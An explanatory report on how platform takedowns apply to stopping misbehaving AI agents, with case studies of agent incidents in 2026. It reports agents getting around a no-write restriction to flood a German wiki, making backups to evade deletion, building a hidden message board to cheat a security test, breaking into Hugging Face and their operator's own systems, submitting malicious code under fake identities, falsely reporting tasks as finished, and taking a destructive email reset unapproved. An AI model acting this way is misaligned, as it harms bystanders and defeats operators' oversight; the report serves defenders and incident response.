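# What mass platform enforcement can teach about shutting down misbehaving AI agents

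## What takedowns are and what a deployed AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take many steps on its own, such as posting on a forum, sending email or running code. Some agents break the rules of the websites they use, and the people who run those sites respond with takedowns, much as they do with human rule-breakers. In a takedown, the party that controls a place online removes content, an account, a site or a service from it. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other large platforms carry out very large numbers of takedowns, and researchers have studied what happens afterwards. How much of that experience applies to AI agents depends first on what a platform stops when it bans an agent.

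A case from Wikipedia shows why the answer is not obvious. In March 2026, volunteer editors discovered that the account TomWikiAssist belonged to an AI agent. They blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. The agent had contributed to articles on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, among other subjects. After the block it could not even reply on its talk page, but it also had a blog. In a post of 12 March, it accepted the block ("I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair") and then complained about how the editors had handled it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports several such posts.

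Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* reports that a human operator directed the banned agent to produce the protests. (An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it.) Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* identifies the operator as the chief technology officer of a Silicon Valley company, who gave an interview about the affair and didn't see it as a big deal. The block ended the account's editing but left the agent, its blog and its operator in place. That may have been enough for Wikipedia, since its editors cared about harm to the articles. Losing the account would have mattered much less if the agent had also been sending fraudulent email, because the block would not have stopped that.

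### From a report to a ban

Large platforms enforce their rules in a fairly standard sequence. A user reports an item, or software that scans posts and accounts flags it. Software or a human reviewer then decides whether the item breaks a rule. If it does, the platform removes it and notifies whoever posted it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses both software and human reviewers on millions of items a day.

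Platforms penalize repeat violations more heavily. On Facebook, a first strike (a recorded violation) usually brings only a warning, and later strikes suspend some features for longer and longer periods, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. After five strikes, Meta may impose further 30-day restrictions on creating content or ban the account, according to its *Disabling accounts*. YouTube removes a channel and all its videos after three strikes, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. Both companies skip the earlier penalties for the worst offences, and a single post of child sexual exploitation is enough for Meta to disable an account.

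The last step is an appeal or another kind of review, after which the platform may restore what it took down. According to IT-Online, TikTok removed about 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million of them, nearly one in twenty, after further review.

Warnings and strikes make sense only if the recipient can learn from them. Meta's *Account Integrity* explains that penalties escalate gradually because removing an account is serious, and people should first have a chance to learn the rules. Yet the largest enforcement numbers come from action against fake accounts, which doesn't rely on gradual strikes. In the last quarter of 2025 Facebook took action against roughly 1.1 billion fake accounts, and automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user complained, as Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee. That total excludes the millions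 of sign-ups that Meta blocks every day. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts as fake any account created to break the rules, and also any personal profile that represents a business, an organisation or a non-human entity such as a pet. On a plain reading, this would include a personal profile for an AI agent, however well the agent behaved.

Platforms have experience both in warning and then punishing people and in deleting manufactured accounts in bulk. It is not clear in advance which experience is the better guide to agents.

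Ban evasion means opening or using another account after a ban to carry on. Organised groups also do this. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 9,000 accounts and other assets that a terrorist organisation operated while it tried to re-establish itself on the company's platforms. Recidivism is the broader term for breaking the rules again after a sanction, on the same account or a new one. It includes the user who waits out a 30-day restriction and then posts the same thing again.

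Displacement occurs when banned activity moves to another place instead of ending. Tom's blog posts were not strictly displacement, because complaining about a block is a different activity from editing an encyclopedia. If the operator had set Tom to work on another encyclopedia, that would have been displacement. A platform can find recidivism in its own records if it recognises the returning user, but displaced activity doesn't appear there, so a platform that checks only its own records will count the ban as a success.

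### The parts of an agent

What survives a ban depends on what the agent was made of. Ash is one agent whose construction is documented. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran Ash and several other agents in February 2026 for *Agents of Chaos*, while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

Ash's model was Kimi K2.5. A model on its own only turns text into more text, so an open-source program, OpenClaw, connected Kimi K2.5 to tools and messaging services. OpenClaw lets the user choose the model, and two other agents in the same study ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. An operator can therefore swap one model for another, perhaps with some loss of quality.

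A folder of text files distinguished Ash from any other agent on the same model. Some files held its persona, operating instructions and notes about its user, and OpenClaw fed these to the model at every turn. Others held long-term memory and a daily log. Ash could edit all of them, including its own instructions.

Other people online saw Ash as an account on the chat service Discord and an email address at ProtonMail. An agent uses each account or service through a credential, which is a key, token or certificate. Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires. This stops one agent without affecting others only if each agent has its own credentials, and many do not. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having a separate identity. Revoking a shared key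 cuts off every program that uses it, including those that did nothing wrong, and the service cannot tell from the key which program did the damage.

An agent also needs computing power. Ash ran day and night on a virtual machine, a rented share of a server, at the cloud company Fly.io. By default, OpenClaw prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention, and it can also start tasks at set times. The model needs far more powerful hardware, which is often located elsewhere. Somebody has to keep paying for all of this. The last component is the operator, in Ash's case a researcher named Chris, who had administrative control of the machine and could change or withdraw the agent's permissions.

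Suppose Discord bans Ash. The agent loses its main channel to Chris and to the other agents, but its mailbox still works and its files still contain a record of what it was doing. The machine keeps running, and the next check-in comes within half an hour. The ban also doesn't prevent Chris from giving Ash another account.

It may be unclear which Ash the ban has hit. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the model, the configured agent, the instance (one running copy), and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent. Thousands of instances can run at once from a single configuration. A ban applies to an account, which may have been used by one instance or by many taking turns.

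Ash and its companions were less independent than this makes them sound. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents needed significant human help to open their email accounts and rarely scheduled their own work unless an owner told them to. An agent like that might well go idle after a ban until a person stepped in. But stronger models have appeared since February 2026, so these findings give little assurance that newer agents would do the same.

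### Who can stop it

The same ban can be sufficient or nearly useless, depending on the operator's attitude and where the model comes from, so four cases need to be considered separately.

The easiest case is an operator who will stop the agent when told. Chris could have shut down Ash's machine at any time. Someone still has to find the operator, get a message through, and make sure the shutdown covers every copy. An operator who is easy to reach may also be unwilling. Tom's operator gave interviews and still thought the Wikipedia editors were wrong.

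Other operators hide or refuse to cooperate. Platforms often encounter such operators in influence campaigns. In the first half of 2026, Meta broke up six networks of accounts that worked together while concealing who ran them. The networks originated in Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan, and comprised about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 pages and 704 Instagram accounts. Asking the people behind them to stop would probably not have persuaded them. If Ash's operator hid or refused to cooperate, someone else who controlled one of Ash's parts would have to stop it.

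An agent can also act against its operator's wishes. In one small example, a researcher with no authority over Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole email set-up, an option it labelled "nuclear". It asked for confirmation, which the same researcher gave twice, and went ahead, losing access to its own mail. Chris had approved none of this. A single incident shows that this can happen but not how often, and Shapira and colleagues state explicitly that they were not estimating failure rates.

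In a case like this, the operator and the platform want the same thing, and the operator can shut the agent down, but it has to notice the problem first. In several of the study's cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, so an operator who relies on the agent's reports may find out late.

A model provider, the company that runs a model and sells or grants access to it, can close a customer's account. Anthropic was such a provider for the agents on Claude Opus. Ash's model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files and run them, so no provider can switch it off. A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse a customer, but the customer can go to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

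This last case can overlap with the others. Ash used an open-weight model, but its owner cooperated fully, so the lack of a provider hardly mattered. Shutdown is harder when the model is open-weight and the operator hides. Then there is nobody to ask and no model access to withdraw, so a shutdown has to target the accounts, the machines and the money.

### How banning an agent differs from banning a person

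Most research on bans is about people. AI agents differ from people in ways that could make a ban more or less effective, and how much each difference matters is an empirical question.

The most obvious difference between a banned person and a banned agent is that the agent can be copied. A person who comes back is still one person with limited hours, while model files can be copied and run many times over. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Both a person and an agent lose their followers and reputation when they open a new account, but the agent's contacts, notes and half-finished work are in files that the operator can move just as easily as the model. If bans on people work mainly because returning is a nuisance, bans on agents should work less often.

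However, platforms already deal with copies that are easy to make. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's American arm removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June 2026 and prevented the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts. Most of these accounts were therefore blocked before they were created. The figures don't show whether the same defences would work against agents that behave more like ordinary users than spam software does.

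Deterrence is harder to assess. A system of escalating strikes relies partly on people's reluctance to lose something they value, and it is an open question whether agents have any comparable reluctance. Some agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so a warning can have no lasting effect on them unless it goes into a file that the model reads later. Even then, the warning might change the agent's behaviour simply by being part of the model's input, which would make it more like a new instruction than a punishment. Deterrence is more plausible for operators, who have money and sometimes a reputation to lose. An agent has no legal standing of its own, so legal penalties have to fall on a person or an organisation.

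An AI agent depends on outside companies in a way that a person does not. Someone banned from Facebook can take up the same cause elsewhere the same day, but an agent cannot run without computing power, and many agents also need a model hosted by another company. A cloud company or model provider could therefore stop an agent on every site at once, which no platform can do to a person. But the platform that spots the misbehaviour usually controls only the account. How well this works therefore depends on whether those other companies will act on a platform's report, and on how quickly an operator can replace whatever they withdraw.

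## Choosing what to remove: content, account, operator, model access or machine

Someone who wants to stop an agent can target its posts, accounts, credentials, operator, access to a model, the machine it runs on, or the payments that keep it running. Different parties usually control these layers. The agent depends on its operator, model, machine and payments wherever it acts, so these layers are upstream of its posts and accounts, which are closer to the damage.

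The table below is a rough comparison. The times are for carrying out a decision once somebody has made it. Finding the right party and persuading it to act can take much longer.

| Layer | Who holds the switch | How fast it works | What survives | Which innocent users it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | The site's moderators | Seconds per post | The agent, which can post again | Few, unless the site restricts posting for everyone |
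| Account | The site | Seconds | The agent, its files and its accounts elsewhere | Anyone who shares the account, and people the site mistakes for agents |
| Credentials | The service that issued them | Seconds to minutes | The machine, the files and access to other services | Every program that uses the same key |
| Operator | The operator, who can stop the agent. A site can only ban the operator's accounts there | Minutes, if the operator cooperates | After a shutdown, stored files and any copies the operator overlooks. After a site's ban, everything outside that site | The operator's well-behaved agents |
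| Model access | The model provider | Minutes | Files and accounts, which the operator can connect to another model | Other people who depend on the same customer account |
| Machine | The cloud company, or whoever owns the hardware | Minutes | Accounts and any backups | Other programs on the same machine |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and payment processors | Days or weeks | Whatever the operator has already paid for | Customers and staff of the operator's legitimate business |

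### The German wiki, May to July 2026

In June 2026, a moderator of DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for software developers, tried to stop a large group of OpenAI's agents by deleting their pages. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the agents were working through timed research questions. Later groups of agents received the same questions, so an agent could help the next group by leaving its answers on the wiki. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the web without writing to it, but they got around that restriction.

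The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on a wiki's practice page on 11 May. On 24 May they began posting lists of links on another wiki, DseWiki, which had few human editors left. A moderator noticed and removed the posts on 2 June, but the agents were still running. Their activity then rose sharply, to about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June.

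The researchers who discovered the activity counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 across six wikis over the whole episode, while the data they released contain 13,403 edits to DseWiki. By any of these counts, most of the editing came after the first clean-up.

The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks. Cornelißen reports that at the peak this removed about 100 pages a day, while the agents added about 400. Agents also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and somebody had to restore it each time. In total, the agents created about 4,600 pages, compared with the 2,640 the wiki had accumulated since 2001.

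Many of the successful deletions probably came too late. Some agents had between 13 and 65 seconds to answer a question, and a ready-made answer was useful to them as soon as it appeared. A page that went up in the morning could help other agents all day before the moderator got to it. For this kind of content, how long a post stays up may matter more than whether someone eventually deletes it.

On 19 June, agents noticed the deletions and began to make backup copies. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) quotes one agent warning the others that a clean-up was under way. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco appeared on the site for the first time, browsing as a person would, according to SiliconANGLE. The editing stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July, on a different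 topic.

The edits and their dates are well documented because the researchers, known as the Nightingale collective, published their data. But they had no access to the agents' reasoning, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they had to make some educated guesses. One was that the agents came from OpenAI, which the company later confirmed. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full, OpenAI refers to an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites" but does not mention stopping them.

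The researchers inferred from the timing that OpenAI stopped the agents, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Willison writes only that OpenAI "presumably" shut them down. The visits on the day before make this the most likely explanation, but a test that reached its scheduled end would have left the same trace. The July edits fit either explanation, because OpenAI could have started another test on another topic.

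It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. Unnamed insiders told Seetharaman and Satter in early September that officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier, which could mean June or August. The European Commission has received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but, according to Nolan, would not say when.

The finding that deletion failed holds despite this uncertainty. The case for acting upstream is weaker because it depends on the inference that OpenAI stepped in on 21 or 22 June. If it did, it stopped the agents within about a day, after almost three weeks of deletions had failed to. But the test may have ended on schedule, in which case nobody stopped them.

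A drop to zero on DseWiki also doesn't mean that the agents had stopped everywhere. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried various venues, and that later findings pointed to activity before and after the period first reported. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though most finds are small and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. The deletions might have pushed some agents to other sites, or the agents might have used several sites from the start.

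On 4 September, Helmut Leitner, who runs DseWiki from Graz in Austria, took the more drastic step of requiring a password for editing, which he provides on request. This ended 25 years of open editing, about nine weeks after the agents' last recorded edits. The password may keep out future agents, but it also inconveniences every human who wants to correct a page. Few people were using the wiki by then, so the requirement probably did little harm, but it could do much more on a busy wiki that relies on casual contributors.

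### Banning agents one by one, or banning their owner

Account bans would hardly have helped DseWiki. Before September, editors did not need a password, and the agents signed their messages with 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica. That is an average of about five messages per name, so by the time a moderator noticed and blocked a name, the agent might well have stopped using it.

Stricter account rules make it easier for a site to block bots. Wikipedia allows bots to edit only if their operators disclose them and the community's editors approve them. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had tried to edit its pages without following those rules (Greig, 2026). Such rules let editors block an undisclosed bot without judging the quality of its edits. Editors still have to recognise that it is a bot, and blocking one account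 doesn't block the operator's other accounts.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, gives an idea of how many other accounts one owner can have. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that the forum's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The forum did not limit how quickly an owner could register new agents.

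Suppose an owner has 88 agents that all post the same fraudulent offer. If the forum bans one of them, the owner loses just over 1% of the fleet and can register a replacement at almost no cost. Banning all 88 one at a time takes 88 decisions, and the owner can keep adding accounts in the meantime. Banning the owner takes one decision and removes every agent the owner runs, including any that have not yet posted, which a moderator looking for bad posts would miss.

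Removing owners instead of individual agents will keep saving work only if a new owner record is harder to get than a new agent account. Moltbook's owner records contained email addresses and handles from the social network X, and a determined person can get more of both. Some of the 17,000 owners might therefore be the same people under different names, in which case the true ratio of agents to people would be higher than 88 to 1.

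The ratio is an average, so a few owners could have held very large fleets while most had one or two agents. It also counts registrations, and many of the accounts may never have done much. Moltbook couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Still, the figures show how misleading a count of banned agents can be. A forum could announce 100,000 bans after removing the fleets of a few large owners, or after removing a small part of every fleet and leaving all the owners in place.

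Some evidence suggests that a few operators can cause most of the trouble. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections (text written so that a model will treat it as an instruction) in the forum's first 72 hours. Researchers attributed most of the injections they observed to a single actor. Banning that actor would have done more to stop the trouble than banning the agents that read and obeyed the injections.

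But the same forum shows how an operator-level ban can punish the wrong person. The open database exposed every agent's key, and anyone with a key could post as that agent. If a stranger had used one of an owner's 88 agents to spread fraud, banning the owner would have removed 87 agents that had done nothing wrong and left the stranger free to use somebody else's key. An owner who was responsible could also have blamed a stranger. Tran makes a similar point about operators who run or take over fleets of agents and then deny owning them.

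Moltbook dealt with the exposed keys at the credentials layer. It briefly went offline and reset every agent's key, according to VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. Nearly all the affected owners were presumably innocent, but the reset was still reasonable because any key could have been in a stranger's hands, and an honest owner needed only a new key to carry on.

### Model access, machines and money

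A model provider can sometimes see an operation that no single site can. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to produce social media posts criticising the United States. The users also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks, and had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. Each social network could see only the posts and accounts on its own site, while OpenAI had the requests that linked them. These were people using a chatbot, but a provider may have a similar view of an agent, since the agent has to send its instructions and much of what it reads to the model.

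OpenAI banned the group's accounts, which ended its access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not remove the group's accounts on the social networks. The group could also have switched to a different model. It is hard to judge how much the ban achieved. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* stresses that the campaign had accomplished almost nothing, so there may have been little harm left to prevent.

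Closing a provider account can also affect people who had nothing to do with the offence. A software company might run customer service agents for 500 shops through one account with a model provider. If one shop uses its agent to defraud customers and the provider closes the account, 499 honest shops also lose their service. The software company could shut off the one shop without affecting the others, and so could the provider if the company labelled each shop's requests separately. The provider would do better to contact the software company first, unless the company is part of the fraud or is too slow to respond.

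Removing machines works badly when the operator uses many of them briefly. In July 2026, in an incident separate from the wiki episode, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Hugging Face described thousands of separate actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Shutting down one of these would have achieved little, since it would soon have disappeared anyway. A cloud company would need to suspend the customer who keeps creating the environments.

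Only the cloud company can precisely shut off the machines an agent runs on. Seetharaman and Satter report that much of the activity on DseWiki came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The wiki could have blocked all of Azure's addresses, but this would have shut out many other customers' programs and any people who reached the wiki through Azure. Microsoft could have suspended one customer, but even that could be far too broad for a customer the size of OpenAI, which uses cloud machines for much more than one misbehaving test.

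Cutting off payments is a slower route, and it won't stop an agent that is doing damage now. An agent with prepaid credit keeps running until the credit is gone, and a cloud company may wait before closing an account with an unpaid bill. An operator who already owns the hardware has little to pay for except electricity. A bank sees only that a customer is buying computing power, which is no evidence of wrongdoing, and freezing the account could also stop the customer's wage and rent payments. But banks usually check identity, so a hidden operator may find it harder to get a new bank account than a new email address. Cutting off payments might therefore make it harder for such an operator to return.

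### Should one act as far upstream as possible?

The experience of DseWiki and Moltbook suggests acting as far upstream of the damage as possible, so that one decision replaces many. This approach has several drawbacks, and not all of them grow steadily with distance from the damage.

One objection is that upstream parties have less context. This is clearly true of banks and mostly true of cloud companies, which see machines and network traffic. It's less true of model providers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public information isn't enough to understand what went wrong with an agent, because it leaves out the agent's written reasoning and browser history. A provider or operator may have both, but they often lack knowledge of the site. A request for code to automate logins could come from a fraudster or from someone testing their own website, and a provider won't usually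 know whether Wikipedia's editors have approved a particular bot. A good decision could well need information from both the site, which knows which rule the agent broke, and the provider, which may know why the agent broke it.

Acting further upstream does not always affect more innocent people, either. If OpenAI did stop the wiki agents, the only users who lost anything were its own researchers. Leitner's password requirement used the weakest and most local power available, yet it affected everyone who might want to edit the wiki. For bystanders, the best party to act is an operator who can stop one agent without affecting others. Bystanders are more at risk when the action comes from further upstream, from a provider or cloud company whose customers share accounts or machines.

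More seriously, the upstream party can be the source of the trouble. OpenAI both operated the wiki agents and provided their model, so the obvious party to ask for help was also responsible for the damage. The events before the Hugging Face breach show that such a party can have good information and still leave an agent running. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board inside the company's network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

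With hindsight, stopping the test looks like the right decision, but the staff didn't know about the later break-in. They had to weigh an odd message board against the loss of a test. Operators will often face this choice, and they bear the losses from stopping while outsiders bear much of the risk of continuing.

MindStudio's *OpenAI Agents Built a Secret Message Board to Cheat a Security Test* reports that about a week after the alert, OpenAI deleted the message board and closed the route that agents had used to create it. Within days, new runs had built a substitute. The article is a software vendor's summary of a talk by two OpenAI researchers, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, OpenAI had much the same experience as the moderator of DseWiki. OpenAI controlled the agents, the model and the network, but it removed the content and let new agents start. Such control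 helps only if the company uses it to do more than remove content.

An upstream party also decides how serious an incident is. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, contacted the company immediately and disclosed the breach publicly the next day, according to the statement in Engadget. It classified the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning a system had acted against its developers' intentions, and considered it similar to cases it had already published. It also disputed that the agents' activity there amounted to hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The distinction may be justified, since the Hugging Face breach was plainly worse, but 400 unwanted pages a day are still an emergency for the moderator of a small wiki.

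These drawbacks suggest a more limited rule. A site should immediately remove the posts and accounts it can, because it controls them and the damage is happening there. If the activity continues, the site should go to the nearest party that can stop all of it without stopping much else. On DseWiki that party was the operator, and on Moltbook it would often have been the forum itself, acting against an owner instead of an agent. If an operator hides or refuses, the site should turn to the model provider or the cloud company. When the operator is also the model provider, as OpenAI was, someone outside the company needs enough evidence and leverage to make it act.

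Even this rule fails when the operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because no model provider or cloud company can stop it. If the operator won't cooperate, each site or service has to block the agent on its own, at least until the authorities find and seize the hardware. A site's success depends on whether it can remove accounts more cheaply than the operator can replace them.

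## Tracing an agent to its operator and getting it stopped

Before a site can ask an operator, model provider or cloud company to act, it has to find out which one is involved. It needs to preserve its logs, group related activity, find the host or provider, notify whoever can stop the agent, and then confirm that it has stopped. These steps overlap in practice, and the site should keep removing harmful posts throughout.

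### From a log entry to a shutdown

Removing an agent's posts can destroy the evidence of who ran it, so a site should first copy the posts, usernames, times, network addresses and any credentials the agent used. This helped OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had left files in an account at a third company, and according to OpenAI's technical report, staff preserved those files before removing them. The files contained credentials that connected the agents to the break-in. Such records may also matter in court. The law firm Steptoe points out that notes agents write to each other could have legal consequences, because American rules on evidence cover data as well as paper documents.

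Investigators need to group accounts because one operator can appear as hundreds of them. Shared addresses, repeated phrases, similar timing and an unusual common task suggest that accounts have the same operator. After the break-in, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 clusters. It used AI models for much of the analysis, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends having a capable open-weight model ready before an incident. A volunteer-run site probably lacks the hardware to run such a model and would need outside help.

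A site can usually trace a network address to a company. Regional internet registries record who holds each block of addresses and publish a contact for abuse complaints. If the address belongs to a cloud company, the site can't see which customer was using it, but the cloud company can look this up from the address and the exact time.

The address may also point to the wrong party. During the Hugging Face break-in, the agents relayed some of their traffic through an account at an unrelated service. The account's owner wasn't to blame, but was still worth notifying, because closing the relay would have hindered the agents. Names are weaker evidence than addresses, because anyone can register as "OpenAIResearcher". According to Nolan, about half the accounts on DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with pages, had names that referred to OpenAI. In this case the names were accurate.

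A useful notice includes exact times with the time zone, addresses, account names and a few sample posts. A cloud company that receives only "please stop your bots" has nothing to look up. If the operator might be hostile, the site may do better to notify the cloud company or model provider first, since warning the operator would give it time to move.

The last step, checking that the agent has stayed stopped, is easy to skip because a quiet site looks like success. On DseWiki, the edits resumed just over a week after they stopped. A site should ask exactly what the operator or provider stopped and when, and whether other copies are still running. For some weeks afterward, it should also keep searching its logs for the old names and phrases.

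### Two incidents in July 2026

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in the week of 13 July. By 16 July, when it disclosed the intrusion, it had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported it to the police. It knew that AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but not who ran them or which model they used.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but staff did not at first connect it to the intrusion. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party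 account that OpenAI had found. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Each company therefore had part of the information needed to trace the agent. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it had recognised the name as OpenAI's by 17 July, when the two companies were already in contact, it could have asked OpenAI about it then and perhaps saved three days.

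Those days mattered because Hugging Face's response was in effect a successful takedown at only one site, and the agents kept running at their source for almost another week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* recounts that the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked them entirely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found and shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed even though OpenAI controlled the agents, the models and the machines.

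The second incident involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from its research systems during a cybersecurity test. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that later that day AISI disabled all users' access to the tested models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

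AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

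| | Hugging Face break-in | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | Hugging Face's systems: 11–13 July. OpenAI's own systems: until 19 July | 25–28 July |
| Detection | Hugging Face: week of 13 July. OpenAI: 19 July | 28 July |
| Attribution | 20 July | Immediate, since AISI ran the agents |
| Containment | Hugging Face: by 16 July. OpenAI: from 19 July, with another model version found on 29 July | Within about an hour of the alert |

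AISI's response, one hour from the alert, looks much better than OpenAI's, but its agents had already been acting outside their instructions for up to three days. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems eight days before the alert that exposed them, and an OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour in late May. Both organisations began stopping the agents soon after they understood what was happening, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem and, for Hugging Face, in finding out whose agents they were.

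AISI didn't have to work out who was running the agent, because the alert came from its own machines. People outside AISI were in a much worse position. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the agent's code, despite pressure from fake identities the agent had created. That stopped the attack on the project, but the maintainer probably had no way of knowing that a British government body was running the agent, and so had nobody to ask to shut it down.

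AISI also had to clean up after the runs ended. One agent had left accounts and files on GitHub, which hosted the project's code, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what remained and notify the users the agent had contacted. Otherwise, another test could have continued from where the first stopped.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call could let a test continue without needing a reason. The new rule should shorten delays if the monitoring classifies the right alerts as severe, which it might not have done with the message board in June.

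### How volunteers followed the wiki agents to other sites

No operator was watching DseWiki from the inside, so outsiders had to work from what the agents had written. Within hours of the Nightingale researchers' report of 4 September, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites where agents had posted. According to Axios, he had given the researchers' published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the wiki agents' odd names and repeated phrases.

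Other investigators used similar methods. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that many looked for identical strings of data posted on different sites at about the same time. Some compared usernames, and others searched for work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. A few traced activity to addresses at Microsoft's Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

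A long, meaningless string that appears on two sites in the same week is strong evidence of a connection, because two people are unlikely to invent it separately. A shared question is weaker evidence, since different companies can test their agents on the same questions. An Azure address adds little on its own because Azure has so many customers. Several of these clues together make a much better case, particularly if the posts date from before September, because anyone could copy the names and phrases once the researchers had published their data.

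The searches found different kinds of sites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question on simple text-sharing sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, the Nightingale researchers counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found traces on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than 10.

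These counts can't be added together, because the lists overlap and the investigators may have had different standards of proof. The counts are also likely to be too low, because volunteers can search only pages that are still public, and they start from phrases they already know. They would miss a group of agents that used other phrases, or a site whose owner deleted everything in June.

Volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company. They can read the posts, but other people hold the records that would identify the operator. The site owner may have the network addresses, the cloud company knows which customer used them, and the operator knows which tests it was running. Several owners of small sites did not answer Reuters, and some may have stopped looking after their sites years ago. By the time of the Axios report, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. When Reuters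 asked how many sites its agents had used, OpenAI said it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

A partial match to known agent activity may still be enough to justify a site owner removing the posts and reporting the addresses to the cloud company. Publicly accusing a particular company should require stronger evidence, such as account records or confirmation from that company.

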